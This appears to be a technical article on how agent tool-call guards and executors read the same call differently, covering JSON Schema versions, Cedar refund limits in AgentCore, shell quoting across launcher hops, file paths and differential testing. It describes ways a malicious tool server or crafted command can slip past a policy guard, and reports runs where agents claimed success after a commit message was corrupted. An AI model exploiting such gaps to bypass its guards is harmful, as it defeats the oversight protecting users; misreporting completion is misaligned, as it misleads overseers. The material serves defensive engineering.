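JSON Schema has several versions, of which draft-07 and 2020-12 are both widely used. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a schema that describes the items of a list one by one, in a notation that 2020-12 dropped. Draft-07 validators accepted the schema and rejected the test arguments, while 2020-12 validators rejected the schema itself. The call is blocked either way, unless the guard skips validation when it cannot load a schema.

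The JSON Schema version can also determine whether a schema forbids undeclared fields. Newer versions have a keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, that can forbid extra fields in an object described by several partial schemas. Draft-07 does not define this keyword, and its validators normally ignore unrecognized keywords. A component using a newer version can therefore reject a field that a Draft-07 component accepts under the same schema.

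In the survey, 99.8% of tools didn't name a JSON Schema version, leaving the choice to the software. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes 2020-12 the default in that case, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that each library applies its own default version. Version differences affected only 17 schemas, so they currently matter much less than default values. A tool's developer can easily prevent them by naming the version in the schema's first line.

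The guard and the executor may also hold different copies of the schema. Aident's *MCP Tool Arguments Arrive as Strings?*, a software vendor's troubleshooting guide, warns that a long-running client may keep an old tool definition for the rest of its session. Suppose the refund tool's developer changes the default speed from "standard" to "instant" and restarts the tool server. A guard with the old copy receives a call that omits the speed, fills in "standard" and approves it. If the guard then forwards the original call, the executor fills in "instant", even though both components apply their own copies correctly.

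References to shared definitions can have the same effect. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, shared definitions within one schema reduce drift between copies, but software must not automatically fetch definitions from external addresses. If one component fetches them anyway, it applies rules that the others don't have.

A tool server can also publish a different schema on purpose. In one test by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, a server added a field to a familiar tool's schema and received private user data through it in 29 of 30 trials. The guard had approved the original schema, which was open to undeclared fields, so it accepted the extra field and left it out of its log. When the researchers closed the approved schema, the guard denied all 207 recorded calls with such a field.

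### A refund limit of 500 in AgentCore

The gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS product from the first refund example, generates a Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, so a parameter's declared type determines its Cedar type. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a JSON Schema `integer` becomes a Long, Cedar's type for whole numbers, and a `number` becomes a Decimal, which is limited to four decimal places.

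Cedar compares the two types with different operators. The symbols `<` and `<=` accept only Longs, the functions `lessThan` and `lessThanOrEqual` accept only decimals, and mixing the types is an error. The tool's schema therefore determines how the policy's author has to write the limit:

```
amount is an integer:  context.input.amount <= 500
amount is a number:    context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.0"))
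```

The author also has to decide whether the limit includes 500. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement is "$500 or less", but the policy tests `amount < 500`, so it denies a refund of exactly 500. Under that policy, 500, 500.0 and 500.00004 should all end in a denial, whether the gateway converts them, rounds them or reports an error. A test at the boundary shows how the gateway handles them only if the policy includes 500, as the two lines above do.

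| Amount in the call | Field is an `integer` | Field is a `number` |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Allowed | Should be allowed under the type mapping; caused an error in a March 2026 test |
| 500.0 | Undocumented: convert to 500, or reject | Allowed |
| 500.00004 | Undocumented: reject, or cut to 500 and allow | Undocumented: reject, or round to 500.0000 and allow |

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* declares the amount as an integer and sends 500 as its example of a call that the gateway should allow under a limit of 1000. Recent versions of JSON Schema also count 500.0 as an integer because its fractional part is zero, but the AWS guides do not state whether the gateway converts it to a Long, or whether it validates arguments against the tool's schema before it builds the Cedar request. A validator would reject 500.00004 for an integer field. Without validation, a conversion that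 cut off the fraction would let the policy check 500 while the tool received 500.00004.

Under the type mapping, 500 in a number field should become the decimal 500.0. In March 2026 chaosreload tested a number field with a policy that permitted refunds below 1000. The gateway allowed 500.0, but 500 and the text "500" both caused evaluation errors. chaosreload concluded that the gateway had read 500 as a Long, which the policy could not compare with a decimal, and noted that AWS did not document this. The explanation fits Cedar's rules, but a reviewer should repeat the test because it rests on one person's work and AWS has since changed the product. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, users now write policies in Dogwood, a language that accepts every valid Cedar policy.

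If the gateway still behaves this way, a correct refund could fail because of the programming language of a component in front of it. Python writes the floating-point number 500.0 as `500.0`, and JavaScript writes it as `500`. JSON Schema does not distinguish between the two. A JavaScript program that only parses the call and writes it again would turn a call that the gateway allows into one that causes an error.

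The third amount has too many decimal places for Cedar. *What even is a JSON Number?* points out that JSON Schema puts no limit on a number's precision. Cedar's own function for converting text to a decimal reports an error when more than four digits follow the point. AWS's *Limitations* says that decimals have four places and a limited range, but not whether the gateway rejects a fifth digit or rounds it away. Rejection is safe, but if the gateway rounds, the policy checks 500.0000 and allows the refund, and the tool may still receive 500.00004. The difference is less than a hundredth of a cent, which hardly matters for a refund in dollars, but the same rounding could matter for a quantity in larger units, such as a drug dose in grams.

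When a policy causes an error, the result depends on whether the limit is written as a permission or a prohibition. If an amount causes an error in a permit, the gateway denies the call, because AgentCore denies everything that no policy permits. But suppose one policy permits refunds by a certain agent and another forbids amounts above 500. If a refund of 5000 caused an error in the second policy, Cedar would ignore the prohibition, and the first policy would still permit the refund. A gateway can prevent this by checking the request's types before it evaluates any policy. The test by chaosreload does not show whether AgentCore does so, because the calls with the wrong type were checked only against a permit. Putting the limit in the permit prevents the problem whether or not AgentCore checks types first.

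A reviewer should send the three amounts, and one far above the limit, through the client library the deployed agent uses. Each amount should be tested with the limit written once as a permit policy and once as a forbid policy. The reviewer should then compare the decision, the log and the arguments the tool received. The reviewer should also send a call with an undeclared field. AgentCore policies must fit the generated schema, so no policy can refer to such a field, and the AWS guides do not state whether the gateway drops it or passes it on.

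These tests are still needed alongside AWS's automated checks. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the service validates each policy against the generated schema before applying automated reasoning. Both checks cover only requests in which the amount already has its Cedar type, so the conversion from JSON remains in the trusted base.

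Cedar's developers also publish an open-source program that generates schemas from MCP tool descriptions. According to its documentation, it turns a `number` into a Long unless the user selects decimals. The program and AgentCore can therefore produce different Cedar schemas from the same tool description. A policy that applies `<` to a `number` field would pass validation on a developer's computer, but AgentCore should reject it.

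In April 2026, tomjwxf (2026) proposed in *feat* that Cedar's tools include a second version of the generator, written in TypeScript. One of Cedar's maintainers replied that the two versions might diverge, and named numbers and undeclared fields among the cases that had needed care. The contributor agreed, withdrew the second version and made the existing code callable from JavaScript instead.

### What provider strict modes fix

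A provider's strict mode applies the schema while the model generates the call. In the tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, OpenAI's strict mode always produced complete calls, so the disagreements over omitted fields disappeared. Strict mode also keeps the model from adding undeclared fields or writing a number as text.

Strict modes don't accept every schema that tools use. OpenAI's requires closed objects, so it would refuse every schema in the survey as the registry served it. Someone, or a client library, has to make a closed copy for the provider while the tool server keeps the open one. Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode also refused the keyword `oneOf`, which is less common than open objects. In the survey, only 2.0% of tools used it or one of three related keywords, but 23.6% of servers had at least one such tool. Many builders may therefore have a tool that needs a simpler schema.

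The closed copy of the schema can also introduce a difference, because OpenAI's strict mode requires null for an unused optional field. One component may treat that null as missing and fill in the default, while another passes null to the tool. The builder therefore has to decide what null means for each such field and convert it before the guard reads the call.

Strict mode also has no control over what a tool server puts in its schema. If a malicious server adds a required field, strict mode makes the model fill it.

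### Coercion or rejection

Developers use coercion because strict checks reject calls whose meaning is clear. *Problem with cursor MCP schema validation numeric vs integer*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a call that set a limit of 1 on the number of results. The field accepted integers, but the editor's adapter classified 1 as a "number" and blocked the call, which protected nobody. The error for a refund of 500 in AgentCore is similar. An agent can often correct a rejected call and try again, but not if its client library always writes the number the same way.

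The case for rejecting values of the wrong type is that coercion sometimes produces the wrong value. The order number "0012" may become 12, which belongs to another customer. The text "false" becomes true in a program that treats all non-empty text as true. If the guard and the executor coerce a value differently, the call that runs is not the one the policy checked.

Coercion, like the repair of malformed calls, is safe for the policy if one component performs it before the guard and every later component uses the result. The same applies to defaults, because filling them in before the guard lets the guard check the speed or currency that the tool will use.

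An executor that coerces after the guard needs a further condition. Let c be the change that the executor makes to a parsed call. For every call a that the guard allows,

```
c(a) = a
```

A strict guard can ensure this by denying calls that write amounts as text, omit any field that has a default, or include undeclared fields. A lenient executor then has nothing to change, provided that both use the same version and copy of the schema. The condition also applies to a framework that coerces values before the guard and again before it runs the tool. The second pass must not change the result of the first, but it would if, for example, each pass removed one pair of quotation marks from a text value.

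A guard that coerces only its own copy and forwards the original is unsafe, because the executor may coerce by different rules. A builder who wants to accept values of the wrong type should therefore coerce them before they reach the guard, and only when the conversion loses no information, such as "450" to 450 for an amount. An order number should stay text, and the guard should deny an amount with more decimal places than its policy language can represent.

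## Shell commands and other arguments that are parsed again

A guard and an executor can parse a call's JSON identically and apply the same schema but still interpret the call's effect differently, because a string argument may contain text in another language. Many coding agents have a shell tool that takes a single string called `command`. The JSON parser reads this string as a sequence of characters, and a shell then parses those characters as a program. Database queries, file paths, web addresses and JSON text inside a string also go through a second parser.

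The agreement condition still applies, but e must now include every program that interprets the string after the JSON parser. If g stops at the text of the command, the guard does not check the programs and arguments that the shell will produce from it. A policy about those programs needs either a guard that parses the command exactly as the shell will or an executor that does not use a shell.

### A commit message through five hops

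Suppose an agent has corrected a label in a program and wants to record the change in Git, a version control system. The message is `Fix "total" label`, including the quotes. The model writes a command for Bash, a common shell, and puts the message in single quotes to keep it together. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, divide the path of such a command into five hops. If every hop works, these strings cross them (vertical bars separate arguments and are not part of the text):

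```
tool serialization   {"command": "git commit -m 'Fix \"total\" label'"}
host wrapper         bash | -c | git commit -m 'Fix "total" label'
shell parse          git commit -m 'Fix "total" label'
process interface    git | commit | -m | Fix "total" label
target program       Fix "total" label
```

In tool serialization, one program writes the command as a JSON string with a backslash before each double quote, and the next program's JSON parser removes the backslashes. The harness, the program that runs the agent, includes a host wrapper that starts a shell. In this example, the wrapper starts Bash with the option `-c`, which tells Bash to run the next argument as a command. Bash then splits the command into four words and removes the single quotes. At the process interface, the operating system starts Git and passes it those words as an argument vector. Finally, Git parses them and takes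 the argument after `-m` as the message.

Some wrappers paste the command between double quotes instead of passing it as a separate argument:

```
bash -c "git commit -m 'Fix "total" label'"
```

An outer shell parses this line first. It treats the double quote before `total` as the end of the quoted text and the one after it as the start of another quoted piece. It joins the pieces and drops the double quotes, so the inner Bash receives `git commit -m 'Fix total label'`. This is a valid command, and Git records the wrong message without an error. With the message `Fix "total due" label`, the space before `due` would fall outside the double quotes and split the command in two. The inner Bash would then report a syntax error because of an unmatched single quote.

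Windows can also lose the quotes when one program starts another. Linux passes the new program an array of strings, but Windows passes it one string, which each program splits by its own rules, as zzz.buzz's *Argv and Command Line Parsing on Linux and Windows* (2018) explains. Even library functions that accept separate arguments may not help, because the ones in Microsoft's C library just join the arguments with spaces, according to Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way*.

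PowerShell, Microsoft's newer shell, parses a command by its own rules, and the external program then applies different ones, a problem Microsoft (2011) described in advice to users. Version 5.1 puts double quotes around an argument that contains a space but does not escape quotes already inside it. Git's command line would therefore contain `"Fix "total" label"`. Under the usual rules for splitting such a line, given in Microsoft's *Parsing C command-line arguments*, double quotes group text and are then removed, so Git again receives `Fix total label`. GitHub's *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes*, a bug report on an attempted fix, calls the trouble with embedded quotes and empty arguments "longstanding".

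Yang and colleagues gave 13 models a similar task on Windows, three times each. The launcher appended the model's command to PowerShell's own command line, so two steps could strip the quotes. All 13 models wrote a correct `git commit` command, but only 1 of the 39 runs recorded the intended message. In 19 of the failed runs, the model reported finishing the task.

### Expansion, truncation and changed argument counts

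Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change: lost quotes, repeated expansion, truncation and a change in the number of arguments.

Expansion is a normal part of how a shell works. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, describe four stages for the standard that Bash and similar shells largely follow:

1. The shell replaces `~` with a home directory, variables with their values, embedded commands with their output, and arithmetic with its result.
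2. It splits unquoted results into separate words.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotes.

Suppose the model writes this command:

```
git commit -m "Refunds over $500 need approval"
```

Bash replaces variables even inside double quotes. It reads `$5` as the fifth parameter of the current script, which is normally empty here, and leaves the two zeros, so the recorded message is "Refunds over 00 need approval". Yang and colleagues would count this as the model's mistake, since every hop delivered the command as written. That attribution makes little difference for a guard. If the guard searches the JSON string for the message, it finds `$500`, but Git receives `00`.

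A later hop can also expand text that the model protected correctly. An interactive Bash session treats an exclamation mark inside double quotes as a reference to an earlier command, and a Windows batch file replaces `%PATH%` with the value of the `PATH` variable.

Part of a command can be truncated before it runs. `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell, ends a command at the first line break, so a multi-line program may lose everything after its first line. Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, runs on software that cuts off a quoted argument after 8,186 units of text.

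Splitting and dropping change the number of arguments. In an example from Greenberg and Blatt, a variable `x` contains `a b`. The command `ls $x` lists two files, `a` and `b`, while `ls "$x"` looks for one file with a space in its name. They cite a script for the game platform Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its author had misunderstood expansion. Losing an empty argument can be equally serious. Suppose a refund program takes an optional note and then an amount:

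```
refund --note "" 450
```

If a hop drops the empty argument, the program takes 450 as the note and finds no amount.

Another reason to compare the values at every step is that one change can hide another. For a Windows launcher with two faulty hops, Yang and colleagues attributed 69 failures to the path, and 38 of those cases still failed when only the first hop was repaired.

### What the text of a command leaves open

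Even if every hop delivers the command unchanged, its text alone does not generally determine its effect. The command `cat "$FILE"` prints whichever file the variable names when the command runs. In Greenberg and Blatt's formal model, the shell's state includes variables, functions, aliases, options and the current directory, and the shell also queries the operating system as it runs. A guard that receives only the text lacks most of these inputs.

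The same shell script can work on one computer and fail on another because their file systems differ. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, describe a Debian bug in a script that ran when a user removed a mail package. The script searched a directory for items of size zero and deleted them with a command meant for files, probably because its author assumed that only files could have size zero. One user's file system also gave directories that size, so the script tried to delete a directory and the removal failed.

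Sometimes the text does not determine whether the command is grammatical. In another example by Régis-Gianas and Treinen, a script runs a program and then defines an alias, a word that the shell replaces with other text. If the program succeeds, the alias expands to `for`, the word that begins a loop. Otherwise it expands to nothing. A later line that begins with the alias is a valid loop in the first case and a syntax error in the second. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will succeed, so none can correctly parse every shell script without running it.

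This rules out a perfect guard for all shell scripts, but a guard can still parse ordinary commands. According to the paper *Morbig*, the shell's published grammar is ambiguous and the division of text into words can depend on evaluation. The Morbig parser, written by Régis-Gianas, Treinen and a colleague, restricts where aliases may appear, and it successfully parsed 31,521 scripts from Debian packages. A guard could likewise define a subset of the language that it can parse reliably and deny everything else.

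The guard must also parse each command by the rules of the shell that will run it. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places in the POSIX standard where shell behaviour is "unspecified" and 17 where it is "undefined", and they found bugs in several widely used shells. One coding agent that Yang and colleagues tested asks the model for Bash but runs the result with the system's default shell, which on some Linux systems is a smaller shell called dash. In their Linux tests, dash changed the meaning of 45 commands without reporting an error and stopped another 27 with an error. On Windows, `cmd.exe` reads an unquoted path that begins `C:\Program Files` as a program called `C:\Program`. The system function that starts programs would look further along the line and find the right one, as Microsoft demonstrates with WordPad. According to Microsoft's reference on parsing, a comma in PowerShell makes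 a list if the command is PowerShell's own, but stays part of the text if the command is an external program.

A policy that checks command strings therefore judges an approximation of what will run. Anthropic acknowledges this in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent's Bash rules match the command text that the model writes, and a rule that denies a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because a differently worded command can run the same program. Anthropic also calls rules that constrain arguments "fragile". For example, a rule that lets a download program reach only GitHub addresses does not match if the address comes from a variable.

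A permission that fails to match only makes the agent ask a person, but a prohibition that fails to match fails open, like the NOMOS rule that looked for a missing field. Claude Code reduces this risk by splitting combined commands and requiring permission for each part. It also asks for approval whenever it cannot fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Some commands that normally only read files can delete or write them with certain options. Claude Code asks for approval when these commands contain an unquoted pattern, since the pattern might expand to a file name that looks like one of those options.

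*CARE* (2026), a command checker for agents, rewrites each command into a standard form before checking it. If it cannot parse a command and the text contains a word on its high-risk list, it denies the command by default. This is weaker than denying every command it cannot parse, because the list has to be complete. Its tests also found groups of commands that parsers for different shells split into arguments at different places.

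Rules on command text can stop accidents, and lecture slides from UT Austin recommend thinking of them that way, but they are much weaker against someone who chooses the text. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents with deliberately constructed commands and found that all eight agents' checkers allowed effects that the policy forbade.

### Replacing the shell string with an argument vector

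A tool can avoid the shell by taking the program and its arguments separately:

```json
{"program": "git",
 "args": ["commit", "-m", "Fix \"total\" label"]}
```

On Linux, the executor can pass this list directly to the operating system. Quotes, dollar signs and asterisks are then ordinary characters, and a policy can test each argument by itself. An argument cannot contain a null character, which marks its end, although a JSON string can. Linux also limits an argument's length. The guard should deny a call that exceeds these limits, so that no library truncates an argument. On Windows, the executor still has to join the list into one string that the target program will split correctly.

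An agent that starts programs without a shell also loses convenient shell features, such as file patterns and sending one program's output to another. That may be why few agents work this way. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of six public agent systems. One splits commands into an argument vector and starts programs without a shell, another writes the model's code to a temporary file, and the other four pass the command text to a shell in some form.

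A model can also fill in separate arguments incorrectly. In a small trial by Li and colleagues, two models succeeded in 25 of 36 attempts with structured operations and 35 of 36 with ordinary shell commands. The models often copied the markers around a piece of text in the instructions along with the text.

The effect of an argument vector still depends on how the target program interprets it. Git, for example, reads configuration files and can run hooks, which are programs that a repository supplies. For this reason, Anthropic's agent asks for approval before it changes to another directory and runs Git there. Other programs treat their arguments as a further command, so a policy that permits one of them with any arguments also permits every program those arguments can name. A policy over argument vectors works best for programs whose options the policy's author has reviewed.

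### How often hops change ordinary commands

Yang and colleagues measured such changes in everyday use. They collected 47,828 shell calls from 261 Windows sessions in which six developers at one company used two coding agents over 11 weeks. Without rerunning the commands, they recorded what each hop received and compared it with the model's command using the receiver's own parser.

Most of their percentages refer to "exposed" calls, which they selected by text alone. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a heredoc (a block of text written directly into the command), a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. No Bash call outside this group changed. A PowerShell call is exposed if it passes an external program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or white space.

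Of the 7,491 exposed Bash calls, 902 (12.0%) changed as they passed through Claude Code's launcher. That is about 3% of all 32,259 Bash calls in the sessions. The rate was 67.0% for calls with a pair of backslashes and 100% for calls of 8,000 characters or more.

The launcher merged pairs of backslashes into single ones. This can alter a program's output without making the command invalid:

```
written:    printf 'C:\\new'     prints  C:\new
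received:   printf 'C:\new'      prints  C: and then ew on the next line
```

The altered command ran in 663 calls with merged backslashes, and in 535 of them (80.7%) the agent received no sign of an error. The 11 truncated commands that ran all failed with an error message. The researchers' repair tool, INTACT, intercepted nearly all the remaining changed calls. Claude Code's permission rules apply to the text the model writes, so in the 663 calls the rules would have checked a different command from the one Bash received. The study does not report whether any of the changes would have affected a permission decision.

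The PowerShell launchers changed 297 (6.6%) of the exposed calls, all at the process interface. Of these, 196 lost a double quote and 127 reached the program with a different number of arguments.

Error messages often pointed to the wrong component. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python syntax error, 306 had contained valid text that the path then damaged. The agent saw each failure as an error in its own command, and it recovered by retrying in only 162 cases.

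On Linux, every command arrived intact when the harness passed it whole to the shell as one argument, including 1,779 calls through four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers and 161,214 further calls from developers outside the company. This is consistent with how Linux starts programs, with no parser between the harness and the shell. Some commands did change when the harness typed them into an interactive session. In public records of agent runs, the error message for a failed reference to an earlier command appeared 2,546 times with these harnesses and never with harnesses that used a non-interactive shell.

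The 12.0% is not a general rate for coding agents, because it comes from one launcher on Windows and depends heavily on the habits of a few developers. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 exposed calls changed, but none of those changes produced an error. The 12.0% may also be too low for the original sessions, because the replay used the shortest wrapper the harness generates, and longer wrappers cut more commands.

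Nobody in these sessions was trying to deceive a guard, so the frequencies do not predict what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who knows that a hop merges backslashes can write them on purpose, so a change that affects 3% of ordinary commands could affect all of theirs. The intact Linux calls do not show that a guard would interpret every command as Bash does, because the study compared the text before and after each hop and did not test how a guard parses it.

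### The cost of one extra parser

QuoteBench isolates the effect of a single additional parser. Li and colleagues wrote 56 tasks in 14 groups. Each group has one ordinary version of a task and three versions with awkward text. In one task, the model must create a file with an exact text that contains quotes, a backslash and expressions that a shell would normally run. For each task, the model writes one Bash command, and a program checks the final files, arguments or Git history exactly.

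The researchers ran each command directly, then again after pasting it between double quotes in an outer `bash -c` command without escaping the quotes inside it. Across eight models, success rates fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Of 415 commands that worked directly, 292 failed with the extra parser. Success rates on the ordinary tasks alone fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, so the loss was not limited to awkward text. Running the commands through a real remote login on the same machine gave nearly identical losses.

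They then added a sentence describing the extra parser to the instructions, without giving advice on quoting, and collected new commands. Six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points, one recovered none, and one lost another 5.4.

| Model | Run directly | Same command, extra parser | New command, model told of the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| Opus-4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
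| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Telling the model also creates a difficulty for the guard. A model that knows about the outer quotes might write the commit command like this:

```
git commit -m 'Fix \"total\" label'
```

The outer shell removes the backslashes, and Git records the right message. A guard that parses this text only once, as an ordinary Bash command, gets a message that still contains backslashes. To get the message Git will receive, the guard has to apply the same parsers in the same order. Changing the wrapper can also break commands that a model wrote correctly for the old one. When Li and colleagues ran the adapted commands without the extra parser, the six models that had adapted scored 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than with their original commands.

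Correctly escaping the command where the wrapper inserts it removed the entire effect in all 448 pairs of model and task, as did running the command from a temporary file. Six models also lost 51.8 to 66.1 points when the researchers pasted commands into a JSON string without escaping them, but lost none with a proper serializer. ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that the extra parser broke, because each command was well formed before the wrapper changed it.

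Li and colleagues selected the tasks from known kinds of failure, so the losses do not show how often deployed agents have such a wrapper or how often it damages a command. The benchmark also has no guard, and its awkward text came from researchers testing accuracy, not from an attacker trying to get a forbidden command past a check. Success on 448 commands is good evidence that escaping repairs accidental damage, but a guarantee against text chosen by an attacker would need an argument that covers every string.

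### JSON text inside a string

Some tools accept a whole JSON document as a string. A settings tool might receive this call:

```json
{"settings": "{\"refund_limit\": 40, \"refund_limit\": 4000}"}
```

The outer object has only one field, so it passes a check for repeated names. The call also satisfies the schema, which declares `settings` as a string. The two limits appear only when the tool parses that string, and the tool's parser determines which one applies.

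Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed 106 servers and found 24 tools, on 6 of the servers, that take JSON text in this way. The tools mention this only in their written descriptions, not in their schemas, so software that generates a policy from the schema cannot detect the second document. When the researchers replayed calls in which models had copied repeated or disguised names into such strings, a guard and an executor written in different languages parsed many of these calls differently.

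A guard with a rule about the refund limit must parse the inner text, reject repeated names in it and check the result against a separate schema. The guard must also handle escapes at each level, because the inner parser decodes sequences that the outer one left as plain characters. The tool's developer can avoid the extra parse by declaring `settings` as an object, so that the values are part of the call's own JSON and the ordinary schema applies to them.

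### Web addresses, table names and file paths

Tools with structured arguments can also reinterpret a value. Yang and colleagues sent test values to 22 MCP servers, and 10 of the servers changed at least one value. A server that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash. When a table's name needed quotes, a database server instead described a table that did not exist. On Windows, a file server that received the name `a:b` wrote to a hidden data stream attached to the file `a`. All three servers reported success, and none of the tools' descriptions mentioned the change.

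These were ordinary errors of interpretation, but each would matter to a policy that compares the original string. A guard should extract the host name from a web address by the same rules as the program that fetches the page. Anthropic's rules for its web tool, for example, ignore letter case and a final dot in the host name. A redirect can lead from an approved address to another, so the guard must also check the new address. With databases, a server can send values separately from the query, which works much like an argument vector. Table names usually have to be part of the query, so the server must quote them correctly or accept only names from a fixed list.

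File paths are small programs for finding a file. Suppose a policy permits reading anything under `reports/`, and the call contains this path:

```
reports/2026/../summary.txt
```

In the path `reports/2026/../summary.txt`, the two dots mean the parent directory. A guard that simplifies the text gets `reports/summary.txt` and allows the call. But if `reports/2026` is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location, the operating system may follow it to `/archive/2026` before applying the two dots, and then open `/archive/summary.txt`. The guard cannot detect this from the text alone, because the result depends on the file system. A relative path also depends on the current directory, and many file systems treat `Summary.txt` and `summary.txt` as the same file.

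Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either matches. If the agent can't determine where a path leads, its file tools refuse the operation. A link could also change between the check and the access, so when a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. These protections cover the agent's own file tools and the file commands it recognizes in Bash, but not a Python program that opens the same file itself.

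## Testing whether two components read a call alike

Documentation can reveal some parser differentials, such as differences in how parsers handle repeated names. But it leaves out many cases and rarely covers how a particular framework configures its parser. Differential testing, which means giving the same input to several programs and comparing the results, can find others.

### Certificates and web servers

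In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues compared eight libraries that check website certificates. Random bytes almost never form a certificate, so the team collected 243,246 real ones, broke them into parts and recombined the parts at random. The resulting 8,127,600 "frankencerts" had the right syntax but often broke the rules for valid certificates.

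The tests didn't require anyone to decide in advance which certificates were valid, because if one library accepted a certificate and another rejected it, at least one of them was probably wrong. The tests produced 208 distinct discrepancies, which came from 15 root causes. One of the flaws, in the GnuTLS library, did not appear with any real certificate in the collection, so replaying ordinary traffic would have missed it.

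Differential testing cannot detect an error that all the tested programs share. This is a serious gap when testing certificate checks, but it matters less for a guard and an executor, because if both misread a call in the same way, the policy still applies to the call that runs.

T-Reqs, a 2021 tool, applies the method to web servers and the proxies in front of them. It generates requests from a grammar, mutates them, sends each one to two servers and compares the responses. Its developers tested pairs drawn from 10 popular products and found many new vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Swig, a security news site.

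*Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, reports that T-Reqs looked for differences only in the body of a request and could not tell which inputs reached new code in a server. Their newer tool, also called Gudifu, compares whole requests and concentrates on inputs that reach new code. At first this favoured requests that the servers rejected, which left little to compare, so the tool now keeps a mutated request only if the server accepts it. A generator of tool calls similarly needs to balance reaching new code with producing valid input, because a differential can occur only when both parsers accept the input.

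### A harness for tool calls

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz adapted the method to tool calls, and a builder can follow their design. The first step is to list every component that parses the call, with its exact version and configuration. They list the same Python module under three settings, which keep the first copy of a repeated name, keep the last, or reject the call. They also list the Go library segmentio twice, before and after the fix for null characters.

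Each component then needs a wrapper, a small program that passes it raw bytes and returns either the resulting call or a rejection. The wrapper should use the same code path as the deployed system. For one official MCP library, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz start the library's server and send it the call over an in-memory connection. For another, they pass the bytes to the library's HTTP handler, which decodes and validates them before the tool's code runs. Testing only a library's JSON decoder can give the wrong result, because the library may configure the decoder differently.

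The inputs come from a JSON grammar and a set of mutations, such as repeating a name, changing its letter case or lengthening a number. A fixed random seed lets another engineer generate the same inputs. The researchers generated all their inputs for one small tool that takes an action, a path and a count, which makes differences easy to interpret. They also included ordinary calls as controls. If two components disagree on a control, the builder should suspect the wrapper or the comparison before blaming a parser.

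The wrappers convert each result to a common form that contains the tool's name and its arguments, sorted by name, with every value labelled with its type. The order of fields then makes no difference, but the text "12" and the number 12 remain distinct. The comparison program should not parse anything itself. If it parsed JSON from the wrappers, it could round two different order numbers to the same value and hide a differential.

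Python distinguishes integers from floating-point numbers, while JavaScript's usual parser has one number type. If the type labels copied each language's types, the labels would differ on every call with an amount of 40. Comparing exact numeric values avoids this, unless the policy language itself separates the types, as Cedar does.

The comparison program classifies each pair of results as an agreement, a differential or a split. A test that records only whether each component accepts the input finds splits but misses every differential. Kallus and Smith (2023) point out in *dippy_gram* that earlier tools guided by code coverage compared only exit codes, so in their own tests of URL parsers they also compared the output. Two components agree when both reject an input, but this reveals little about how they read valid calls, so Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz count only inputs that at least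 one component accepts.

For each differential, the builder then runs the policy on both readings. With g as the guard's parser, e as the executor's and D as the decision procedure, the dangerous case is

```
D(g(b)) = allow  and  D(e(b)) = deny
```

A repeated comment field will usually fail this test, because the policy does not depend on the comment. The result helps decide which differentials to repair first, but the others still matter because the policy may change.

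### Three parsers and four inputs

Suppose a refund tool takes an integer order number and an amount. The table compares Python's JSON module under default settings, JavaScript's `JSON.parse`, and Go's original JSON package when it fills in the tool's declared fields. Each result shows the order number, then the amount.

| Input | Python | JavaScript | Go | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"order": 17, "amount": 40}` | 17, 40 | 17, 40 | 17, 40 | All agree |
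| `{"order": 17, "amount": 4000, "Amount": 40}` | 17, 4000 | 17, 4000 | 17, 40 | Go differs from both others |
| `{"order": 9007199254740993, "amount": 40}` | 9007199254740993, 40 | 9007199254740992, 40 | 9007199254740993, 40 | JavaScript differs from both others |
| `{"order": 17, "amount": NaN}` | 17, NaN | Rejects | Rejects | Python splits from both others |

Of the 12 comparisons (three pairs on four inputs), six are agreements, four are differentials and two are splits. No pair agrees on every input. If the test had included only the first two inputs, Python and JavaScript would have looked interchangeable.

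Whether a differential is dangerous depends on which component is the guard. The second input gets past a limit of 500 only if Go is the guard and one of the others is the executor. A policy that limits only the amount gives the same decision for both readings of the third input. If the policy also requires the customer to own the order, the third input can be dangerous whichever reading the guard gets, depending on who owns the two orders. If a rejection stops the call, the fourth input cannot cause a forbidden refund in any pair that includes JavaScript or Go.

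### Observing a hop without running the command

The harness gives each parser the same bytes. In a deployed system, a gateway or launcher may change the bytes first, so the builder also needs to know what each component received. Rerunning a recorded command to find this out could delete a file or send a second payment. Yang and colleagues instead use a "witness", which keeps the agent's normal way of starting a program but replaces the final program with one that only reports what it received.

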